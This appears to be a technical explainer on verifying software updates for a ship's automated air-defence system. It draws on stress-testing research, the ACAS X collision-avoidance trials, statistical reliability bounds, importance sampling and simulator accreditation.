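Suppose the ship queries a helicopter once a second for up to three seconds. Each time, the reply arrives intact with probability 0.88, is lost with probability 0.10, or arrives garbled with probability 0.02. The system is supposed to fire only after three lost replies, but a programming error makes it also fire immediately after a garbled one. Let R be zero, and let d be 20 for a run that was nowhere near failure and 5 for a near miss.

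| What happens | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three replies arrive | 0.68 | −0.4 | −20 | −20.4 |
| Two are lost, the third arrives | 0.0088 | −4.7 | −5 | −9.7 |
| Three are lost and the ship fires | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0 | −6.9 |
| The first is garbled and the ship fires | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0 | −3.9 |

The program should report the garbled reply, which is twenty times as likely as three lost replies. But the developers have to choose the penalties carefully. If d were 2 instead of 20 in the first row, the total would be −2.4, the highest in the table, and the program would report a safe flight as its best result.

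With thousands of possible disturbances at each step, the program can't try every sequence. Lee and colleagues use a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which records the sequences tried so far as a branching tree. At each fork, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward from that branch so far, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the program has taken this branch, and c is a constant. Q favours branches that have gone well, and the second term favours those that the program has seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new branch, finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages.

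Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they had the search choose random seeds instead of disturbances. The search returns to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the beginning. A navy could test a contractor's module this way without seeing its code, as long as the simulator takes all its random numbers from seeds that the tester controls.

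The result is a list of seeds that replays the whole failure. Developers can add the list to the permanent set, but they should also record the wind, aircraft movements and other disturbances that the seeds produced. This is because a later version may behave differently early in the run, and the same seeds might then lead to a different situation.

The probability of the likeliest path to a failure can be lower than the total probability of that failure. In the example, the first reply has a 2 per cent chance of being garbled, but the ship has about a 6 per cent chance of firing within three seconds, because the second or third reply could be garbled instead. Estimating the total probability of rare failures requires other methods. A search that finds no path to a failure also doesn't prove that none exists. Which path is likeliest depends on the developers' own probabilities, so if they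 have underestimated how often transponders fail, the search will tend to miss those failures.

Researchers have since adapted the method. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a search based on deep neural networks was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the reward to account for a failure's severity as well as its likelihood. This would suit the ship, where firing at a friendly helicopter is a worse failure than briefly locking on to it.

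### Searching for new failures

An ordinary stress test of the new version would find many failures that the old version shares. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, changed the reward so that the search looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. They run two copies of the simulator side by side with the same seeds, one for each system. For an old and a new version, the reward at the end is the sum of two parts:

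- +R if the new version fails, or −d_new if it passes
- −R if the old version fails, or +d_old if it passes

If R is 20 and a version that passes does so by a margin of 15, the reward is 20 + 15 = 35 for a new failure and −35 for a repair. The reward is 0 if both versions fail (20 − 20) or both pass by the same margin. New failures therefore rank highest among the four groups from step 4. As before, the search also adds the logarithms of the probabilities, this time from both simulators, so likely new failures score higher than unlikely ones.

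The shared seeds produce the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. Once one aircraft climbs and its counterpart descends, the same seed may produce different disturbances in the two simulators. The search can then get a high reward by finding seeds that happen to give the new version worse disturbances. Developers can check for this by rerunning both versions with several hundred other seeds, starting from the point where they diverge. If the new version fails about as often as the old one, the update probably didn't cause the failure that the search found.

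### ACAS X, a civil example

ACAS X tells airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when their aircraft is about to collide with another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed this civil system to replace an older one called TCAS. The published record on ACAS X describes large-scale simulation much more fully than the navy's public statements about Aegis do.

TCAS uses many handwritten rules. Katz and colleagues say that any change to them could affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict, so even small changes needed extensive analysis. ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. The version for airliners describes each situation with five values: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advice already given and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The table lists a penalty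 for every possible piece of advice in each situation, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest penalty.

A computer calculates the penalties by working backwards from the moment of collision. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for giving advice. One second before, staying level has a 0.3 probability of collision, so its expected penalty is 300. Climbing reduces the probability to 0.1, so its expected penalty is 100 + 1 = 101, and the system would advise climbing. The computer then uses these results to repeat the calculation for two seconds before, and so on. The small penalty for giving advice keeps the system from alerting pilots when there is little danger.

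A manufacturer updates ACAS X by loading a new table, which is easy to install but may not be simple to check. If developers raise the penalty for giving advice from 1 to 2 and recalculate, the change can spread backwards through much of the table, and nobody can read all the entries to see which situations it affects. Checking a new table therefore involves some of the difficulty of checking a retrained network.

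To generate realistic encounters, researchers used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They found the times when aircraft came near each other and fitted two statistical models to those encounters. One samples the starting positions and speeds, and the other samples how each aircraft turns, climbs or changes speed from moment to moment. Because the models capture which values tend to occur together, they can produce millions of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones.

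The main pass/fail check is whether two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues give results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory for a 2018 prototype of ACAS X. In 75 million simulated encounters, the rate of near collisions fell from 4.4 per 10,000 encounters with TCAS to 3.6 with ACAS X. It fell from 2.2 to 1.7 in another set of 6 million encounters, and from 411 to 187 in a much harder set of 100,000. In a fourth set, ACAS X gave fewer than half as many alerts as TCAS.

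These are totals, and an improved total can include new failures. The ordinary stress tests first tested an earlier prototype of ACAS X on its own, looking for near collisions. With two aircraft, the search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the advice to climb brought them together. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 positions. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same vertical instruction. The ACAS X developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

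The 18 and 25 per cent figures are not failure rates, because the tests started from dangerous positions and then searched for failures. They do show that searching works, since random sampling, given the same computing time on an ordinary laptop, found no near collisions from the two-aircraft starting positions.

The differential search then compared the 2018 ACAS X prototype with TCAS from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and these came from ten starting positions. Many involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending very fast while turning. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before giving advice, which reduces unnecessary alerts, but in these cases the delay left the pilots too little time. In one encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely, while ACAS X gave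 advice that led to a near collision.

When Lee and colleagues reversed the roles, they found 39 near collisions that only TCAS had, from 22 starting positions. This agrees with the large random samples, in which ACAS X was safer overall. The researchers judged all 28 ACAS X-specific failures to be very rare in practice. Regulators could therefore reasonably accept these failures, knowing what they were, in exchange for fewer collisions and false alarms. The navy could make a similar decision if it knew that its new threshold endangered helicopters only in particular circumstances.

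Lee and colleagues suggest using their method to compare successive versions of one system, but this experiment compared two different systems. Two versions of ACAS X would probably agree in many more encounters, which could make their differences harder to find.

### What carries over to weapons

The procedure is well suited to the navy's system too. The navy could build a model of helicopter and civilian traffic from its own radar recordings and test both thresholds in a million simulated approaches. It could also use a differential search to find the most likely case in which the new version would shoot at a friendly aircraft and the old version would not.

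But collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case. Every pilot wants to avoid the collision, and a computer can recognise a near collision from two distances. Five values are enough to describe the main decision, and civil aviation provides enormous amounts of data. The Red Sea engagements would supply far fewer examples of drones attacking ships, and the attackers, unlike the pilots, were trying to get past the other side's defences.

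ACAS X was also developed at a very different pace. According to Katz and colleagues, developers spent 15 months tuning it, alternating between simulation and changes to the logic, and rerunning the simulations after each change was a burden even with that much time. They also flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct both the system and the simulator. A nine-month trial in normal operations still showed that the system needed further changes. A navy that has two weeks to respond to a new drone can rerun simulations but has no time for a flight trial of that length.

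Whenever the aircraft collision-avoidance systems TCAS and ACAS X issue an instruction to manoeuvre, they also broadcast a message, and regulators and researchers collect these messages to look for problems. A ship's system could have a similar, inexpensive feature that records every object it nearly fired at, and developers could turn the records into new scenarios. The navy would have to store or encrypt the records, since broadcasting them openly would help the enemy.

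### Choosing which tests to run again

After a small change, developers may not want to run every scenario. Retesting after upgrades accounts for 80 per cent of software maintenance costs, according to an estimate cited by Hickey and colleagues. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* distinguishes three ways to save effort: running the most informative tests first, removing tests that duplicate others, and selecting only the tests that a change could affect. Just over half of the 122 studies it covers deal with the order of tests. Reordering tests is the safest option, because developers who run out of time know which tests remain.

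For ordinary code, testers can choose which scenarios to rerun by recording which parts of the program each one uses. If an update changes only the function that plans how the gun reloads, and 400 of the 10,000 scenarios use that function, the other 9,600 should give the same results as before. This reasoning fails if the change has effects that the records don't show. For example, a slower reload calculation might delay the radar software on the same computer, even though neither program calls the other.

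Records of which components each scenario uses don't help developers choose which scenarios to run after a neural network is retrained. If the network classifies radar tracks, every scenario with a radar track uses it, so the records would select all of those scenarios. Developers who want to run fewer have to guess which ones the retraining has affected.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) show in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* that such a guess can be badly wrong. They simulated two robot arms fitting a peg into a hole, with separate trained networks for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. When they replaced only the reaching network, the success rate of the whole task rose by as much as 55 percentage points or fell by as much as 59, depending on which networks they combined. One network succeeded in 88 per cent of tests on its own,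 compared with 32 per cent or less for its alternatives. Measures of how differently the networks behaved did not identify it.

A retrained classifier could agree with the old one on 99.9 per cent of tracks, yet all the tracks on which they disagree could be helicopters. A navy that skipped most tests because of the high agreement rate might miss this.

Testing the replacement network by itself worked better. Qin and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether to accept an update, using 48 cases that had a reference answer. Testing the network alone gave the right answer in 36 cases. Repeating the tests of the whole task also gave 36 right answers, and some of its errors arose because its rule tolerated small losses that the reference answer counted as regressions. A combined method, which repeated the whole task only when the result of the network test was close, was right in 39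 cases with half the effort of full retesting. This is weak evidence for the combined method, because the difference is only three decisions on one simulated task. The results do suggest that developers should begin by testing a new classifier directly on a large collection of labelled tracks, which is much faster than simulating whole attacks.

Developers can also guard against a wrong guess by adding scenarios at random. Suppose the navy selects 1,000 of its 10,000 scenarios because they contain slow objects, but the update's 50 new failures are all among the other 9,000. The selected tests will find none of them. If the navy also runs 1,000 of the others, chosen at random, the chance of missing all 50 is only about 0.3 per cent. But if the update has caused just one new failure, the random tests will miss it eight times out of nine.

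Selecting a subset of scenarios therefore makes most sense during development, when programmers want a quick answer several times a day. Before a release, a navy with enough computers has little reason to select. If each run takes a minute, 600 computers can run one version through all 10,000 scenarios in about 17 minutes.

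## What a given number of passed runs proves

The same 600 computers could run the new version through a million freshly drawn scenarios in about 28 hours. If it passes them all, the navy can claim only that the version's failure rate is below a certain limit, and premise 3 holds only if that limit is no lower than the runs support.

### The bound of 3/n

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in one run. It then passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean record would be. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the *p* at which the chance of such luck falls to 5 per cent:

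(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* clean runs, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this length would have produced a failure at least 95 times out of 100. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. If one run fails, the 95 per cent bound rises to 4.7/n. That bound applies only if the developers leave the fault in, because fixing it creates a new version that has not been run.

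A million clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. If a force's systems together make 100,000 decisions a day of the kind tested, that rate would mean a failure about once every three days and an 88 per cent chance of at least one in a week. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the million runs don't show that it is. To claim an average of less than one failure a year, the force would need about 110 million clean runs, which would take the 600 computers four months.

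The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the scenario set. If one encounter in a thousand involves an allied helicopter, a million runs include only about 1,000 such encounters. A system that fired at 3 of every 1,000 allied helicopters and had no other failures would have an overall failure rate of 3 in a million. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, argues similarly that concentrations of risk in self-driving cars matter as well as the overall failure rate.

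### When a million runs are worth a few hundred

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that developers sample each kind of situation as often as it will occur in operation, and that the software doesn't change. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* adds that the pass/fail check must catch every failure and raise no false alarms.

The assumption that runs are independent is the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose the navy writes 250 situations and has a computer make 4,000 variations of each, with slightly different winds, speeds and bearings, for a total of a million runs. If the system's success depends only on the basic layout of each situation, it will pass or fail all 4,000 variations together. The million runs then amount to only 250 independent tests, and the bound is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. With 100,000 decisions a day, that would allow 1,200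 failures a day instead of one every three days.

Real variations fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a rough idea of how much the repetition is worth:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of variations of each situation, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variations of the same situation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. If ρ is only 0.1, the million runs give about as much evidence as 2,500 independent runs. Adding more variations would barely help, because the effective number of runs can never exceed 250/ρ, or 2,500 here. The navy would learn more by writing another 250 situations.

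Developers can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because they need to see failures to tell whether failures cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat the clustering as a second unknown, modelling both the chance that any run fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous one did. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also drops the assumption of independence. These methods avoid a false assumption, but they can't make 250 situations provide as much evidence as a million.

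The second assumption fails when the set contains the right situations in the wrong proportions. A navy that drew dead transponders and drone attacks separately, as in the earlier example, would simulate the two together in one run in 10,000, although they occur together in one flight in 100 at sea. A million runs would include the combination about 100 times. If all 100 passed, the system could still fail in 3 per cent of such encounters. That would mean 3 failures in every 10,000 real flights, a hundred times the rate the navy thought it had ruled out.

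As with fixed software, every update starts a new series of runs. If the navy released a version every eight days, the average interval of its Red Sea feedback loop, 600 computers running continuously could complete about 6.9 million runs between releases. The bound would be 4.3 failures in 10 million decisions, or one failure in 23 days at 100,000 decisions a day. The navy would have replaced the version twice by then, so it might never learn from operations how often any single version failed.

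### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation faced an extreme version of this problem because regulators wanted certain failures to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once, and one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

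Developers hoped to do better by recording how the failure rate fell as they removed bugs and then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

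Butler and Finelli allowed an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. They set such cases aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a ship's air defence is closer to the exception. Suppose a ship faces ten possible engagements a month, and the navy wants the yearly chance of firing at a friendly aircraft to be below one in 1,000. That requires 360,000 clean runs, which take the 600 computers ten hours. Meeting the same standard for the whole force, which makes 100,000 decisions a day, would take the same computers about 350 years. The number of runs may therefore be practical for one ship but impossible for a large force of drones.

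Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no initial opinion, the probability that a system will run for a further time *t* without failing, after a clean period t₀, is

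t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of working for another 1,000. Likewise, after a million clean runs, the force has an even chance of making its next million decisions, about ten days' worth, without a failure. The chance of a whole year without failure is below 3 per cent. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with a more favourable belief about the system, and most of the confidence then comes from that belief.

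Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. The testers had to increase the total running time almost twelvefold to lengthen the average time between failures less than fourfold, because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini say military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones because armed forces accept the greater risk of faults in more complex technology in return for protection against an enemy. Looser requirements take fewer runs to check. A limit of one failure in 10,000 needs only 30,000 clean runs, but somebody still has to decide that this limit is acceptable.

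The best-known version of the argument, in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016), concerns self-driving cars. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula that leads to 3/n, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in the previous six or so years. For reported crashes of any kind, which are far more common than deaths, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough.

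Showing an improvement takes much more testing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if self-driving cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, 40 times the distance needed for the simpler claim. A navy trying to show that a new version is slightly better than the old one has the same difficulty, although running both versions in the same scenarios reduces it.

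*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind, including RAND's, assume a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is fair in general, but it doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a record with no failures. The figures for improvement do use the bell-shaped approximation, but they involve dozens of deaths, enough to make it fairly accurate.

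### What has changed since 1993

Computing has become much cheaper, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short review after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the pass/fail check can be fully trusted. More runs can't remove these doubts, so spending an afternoon examining the pass/fail check may be more useful than doing another billion runs.

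Littlewood and Strigini also said that the limit on how reliable software can be shown to be depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system allow stronger claims than an air traffic control network does. They had set no fixed limit, and they rejected the common reading of their work that put one at, often, one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

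Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended RAND's calculation as a useful best case, though he conceded that its assumptions, such as an unchanging car and unchanging roads, are normally wrong. If a developer's evidence would be too weak even under those assumptions, it is certainly too weak when the car or the roads change.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a statistical approach to staged release called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers predict only a limited period ahead and extend deployment as safe operation accumulates. As a rough guide to the pace, the earlier formula allows an observer with no prior opinion to be 90 per cent confident, after a million clean decisions, that the next 111,000 will also be clean. That is about one day of operation for the whole force, or eleven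 days for a tenth of it.

### Making rare failures happen more often

To estimate a failure rate, rather than just put an upper limit on it, developers have to see some failures. The typical error of an estimate based on *k* failures is about 1/√k of the estimate, so reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. If failures happen once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs, which would take the 600 computers nearly four months.

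*Importance sampling* reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. Each run receives a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in operation / probability of the scenario in the simulation

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose the ship fires at its helicopter only when the transponder is dead, the sea is rough and three drones are attacking. This combination occurs in one encounter in 100,000, and the system then fails one time in ten, so the overall rate is one in a million. The navy decides to put the combination into one run in ten. It makes 10,000 runs, of which about 1,000 contain the combination and 100 fail. Since the navy has made the combination 10,000 times too common, each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate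 is

100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million

With failures in 1 per cent of runs, the navy gets its 100 failures after 10^4 runs instead of 10^8, and the computers finish in 17 minutes. This is the ideal case, in which every failure has the same weight. If a few failures have much larger weights than the others, they dominate the sum, and the navy needs more runs for the same precision.

The method is dangerous when the system has a fault that the developers did not think to favour in the sampling. Suppose the system also fires at allied helicopters in ordinary conditions, once in 100,000 encounters. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. Only 9,000 of the navy's runs have ordinary conditions, so there is a 91 per cent chance that none of them shows the second fault. The navy would then report one failure in a million, with a stated error of about 10 per cent, when the true rate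 is 11 times as high. If the fault did appear in a single run, that run would have a weight of about 1.1, and the estimate would jump to more than 100 in a million. Such a jump would warn the navy that the sampling had favoured the wrong conditions.

As a precaution, making a million plain runs as well takes little computing. These would almost certainly reveal the second fault, which would appear about ten times. If none of them showed a fault, the 3/n bound would at least give an upper limit on the rate of any fault the favoured runs had missed.

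Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Using recordings of ordinary traffic, they trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the car under test. Most moments on a road are harmless, so they removed those from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. They reported that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the result.

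The claim of no bias depends on the traffic model, because the weights correct only for known differences between the simulated drivers and the recorded ones. The method would help little with faults unrelated to other drivers, such as a camera that low sun can blind. A navy would also have trouble estimating the top half of the fraction. Feng and colleagues could use recordings to estimate how often drivers cut in front of one another, but few recordings show how often three drones attack while a helicopter is returning.

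Hard scenarios can be useful even when their probabilities are unknown. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a test that gives extra runs to the kinds of situation where a system is most likely to fail. If the system's true failure rate is higher in the test than in operation, a bound from the test is also a safe bound for operation, without any need to calculate weights. But this works only if the testers correctly identify the hard situations. In the ship example, extra runs with rough seas and dead transponders would leave fewer runs for ordinary encounters with allied helicopters, where the second fault appears.

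### Using the same scenarios for many updates

The 95 per cent confidence applies to one version tested once. Suppose developers submit 20 candidate updates one after another, all of them unacceptable, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, and the developers would probably release that one.

If every candidate faces newly drawn scenarios, a stricter standard solves the problem. The navy can allow each candidate only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck, which keeps the chance that any of the 20 does so just under 5 per cent. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the bound becomes 6/n instead of 3/n, so each candidate needs twice as many runs to reach the same bound.

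This correction fails if the candidates all face the same scenarios, because the developers learn from each rejection. A version that fails in 1 per cent of situations would fail about 100 of the 10,000 scenarios. If the developers are short of time and add a narrow exception for each failure, such as holding fire at bearings between 40 and 41 degrees, the revised version will pass all 10,000, and the formula will give a bound of 3 in 10,000. On new scenarios it would still fail almost 1 per cent of the time, more than 30 times the bound. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. A neural network trained on the scenario set can overfit without any shortcuts by the developers, by adjusting to the peculiarities of those scenarios.

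The usual remedy is to hold some scenarios back. The developers work with one set as much as they like, while a separate team keeps another and uses it only to decide on a release. The team should report as little as possible, ideally just whether the version passed. The developers learn something even from that, and after enough attempts they may find a version that passes the held-back scenarios by chance. When a version fails, they will also need to see the failed run to understand why. That scenario then belongs in the permanent regression set, and the team has to add a new one to the held-back set.

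A navy that generates its scenarios by computer can easily replace them. It can draw 10,000 new ones for each release and use them in only one test, although they will all leave out anything the generator leaves out. Recorded engagements are much harder to replace. If the navy has 50 and holds back ten for testing, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that a version that passes all ten has a failure rate below 26 per cent, and the developers lose the use of a fifth of their best data.

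### How much the old version's record may count

Starting from zero after each update seems wasteful. If the old version passed ten million runs and served for years, and the new one differs by a few lines of code, the old record must be some evidence about the new version. Salako and colleagues note that IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, accepts past experience as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too severe, because small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable, but it is difficult to quantify how rarely.

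Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, do this with a single probability, *c*, which expresses how confident an assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version's failure rate is known to be p_A, then before anybody tests the new version, its expected failure rate is at most

1 − (1 − p_A) × c

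If the old version fails once in a million runs and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the update has done no harm, the formula gives a failure rate of about 1 in 100, which is ten thousand times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining 1 per cent of doubt, because the formula allows for the possibility that a worse version fails every time.

Fairly few new runs remove most of this pessimism, since a version that always failed would fail on its first run. After 10,000 clean runs, the same worst-case reasoning gives an expected failure rate of about 1.4 in a million, or about 5 in a million if the assessor had been only 90 per cent sure. The 3/n bound for the same 10,000 runs, which ignores the old version's record, is 300 in a million. That bound is slightly different from an expected rate, but the old record clearly lowers the estimate a great deal, if the assessor's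 confidence is justified.

Littlewood and colleagues also point out that when a new version is certainly no worse than the old one, starting with the same beliefs about both and then adding the new test results can be far too optimistic, even though it seems cautious. An update that makes the system safer by making faults rarer also makes them harder to find, so the same number of clean runs is weaker evidence that there are none. For example, suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to contain a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, and the update is known to make any such fault ten times rarer. An assessor who overlooks this and applies the old beliefs to 10,000 clean runs of the new version will conclude that a fault is almost impossible, since it should have appeared about ten times, and will expect one failure in 22 million runs. But a fault that appears once in 10,000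 runs has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden. The correct failure rate is one in 37,000 runs, about 600 times the assessor's estimate.

The same approach applies when conditions change but the software does not. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous and wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises the guaranteed confidence in the claim from 84 to 90 per cent. More winter driving adds less and less, because it does not remove the assessor's doubt about whether winter is a fair guide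 to summer. They leave the case in which software and surroundings change together to future work, though that is the usual case for a navy responding to a new drone.

All these results depend on initial beliefs, and critics object to those beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the conclusion is very sensitive to them when a test produces few or no failures. The methods described here reduce this problem by asking the assessor for only one or two probabilities and assuming the worst about everything else. Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect see such figures as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, which highly recommends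 probabilistic testing for the most critical software, recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it.

An assessor can base *c* partly on experience. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. If a navy had issued 55 updates and none had done any harm, a standard formula for an observer with no prior opinion, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would give a probability of 56/57, or about 98 per cent, that the next one would be harmless. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 harmless updates. The navy would also have to be sure that it would have noticed any harmful updates, and that the next update resembled the others.

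Unlike a routine repair, the lowered threshold removes the speed limit that gave the old version its clean record with helicopters, so an assessor has little reason to think the new version is no worse at sparing them. For that behaviour, *c* should be low and the navy should rely on new runs. The old record is much better evidence about fast missiles, which both versions treat the same way unless the gun is already firing at a drone.

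## Whether the simulator matches the real system and its surroundings

Part of the old version's record comes from use with missiles at sea, but all the new runs take place in a simulator. If the simulated radar or helicopter behaves differently from the real one, the new version may pass a million runs and still fail on its first patrol. Premise 4, that the simulator's results match reality, therefore needs evidence from outside the simulator.

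### Validation and accreditation

After engineers validate a simulator against the real system, an official can decide that it is good enough for one stated use. This decision is called *accreditation*. The navy's simulator might accurately predict how many drones get past the gun but poorly predict how often a helicopter's identification reply gets lost. An official could then accredit it for deciding how much ammunition the ship should carry, but not for deciding whether an update is safe for helicopters.

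*Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) recommends that accreditation require evidence both that developers built the simulator by established procedures for safety-critical systems and that its outputs have a statistically significant correlation with real observations. Correlation alone is a weak standard, because a simulator in which every drone arrived ten seconds late would correlate perfectly with reality and still be wrong every time. Coley and colleagues work for companies that make simulators, so they have an interest in wider use of simulation, but they also want stricter accreditation than regulators require.

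The most direct evidence comes from *matched trials*, in which engineers run the same situation live and in simulation. For a fighter, that means comparing flight data with the results when a simulator pilot faces the same scenario and threat, according to *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The navy could fly an uncrewed target at the ship, record the wind, waves and flight path, and enter them into the simulator. Because the live trial also contains chance events that engineers can't reproduce, they should repeat the simulated run a few hundred times with different random seeds and check whether the live result is unusual among the simulated ones.

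### The parts that can be wrong

Coley and colleagues list sensor models among the main unsolved problems. They add that military sensors are often more capable than those on cars, and so harder to model. For example, a ship's radar receives one echo directly from a low-flying helicopter and another that has bounced off the water, and the two can briefly cancel. The helicopter's track then breaks off and restarts, and the ship's system may treat it as a new, unidentified object. A simulator that doesn't model reflections would show one unbroken track.

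Small errors in simulated vehicle motion can also change a result. If the real ship rolls 0.1 degrees further than the simulated one at the moment of firing, the shells pass 3.5 metres from their aiming point at a range of two kilometres, far enough to miss a small drone.

A simulator can easily make communications better than they really are. It may deliver every message instantly, while the real network takes half a second. In that time, a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes 150 metres closer.

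A simulator may also stop its clock while the decision logic calculates, which hides delays that would matter on the ship. Suppose the system must decide every 100 milliseconds and needs 5 milliseconds for each object it considers. Ten objects take 50 milliseconds. The lower threshold makes it consider birds, drones and helicopters as well, perhaps 30 objects in all. That takes 150 milliseconds, so the system starts to act on out-of-date positions. Developers can find this fault by running the software on a copy of the ship's computer connected to the simulation.

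Other actors are probably the hardest part to simulate. The developers may have measured how quickly watch officers react during exercises, when the officers were expecting an attack. Enemy equipment is even harder to model, because the navy has to rely on intelligence estimates until it recovers a drone. Coley and colleagues point out that a self-driving car works in a fairly benign environment, even though drivers can be aggressive and erratic, whereas a military simulator needs opposing forces with realistic tactics.

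### The limit set by live trials

Call a scenario a *missed failure* if the system passes it in simulation but would fail it in reality. Every real failure is either one that also appears in simulation or a missed failure, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + missed-failure rate

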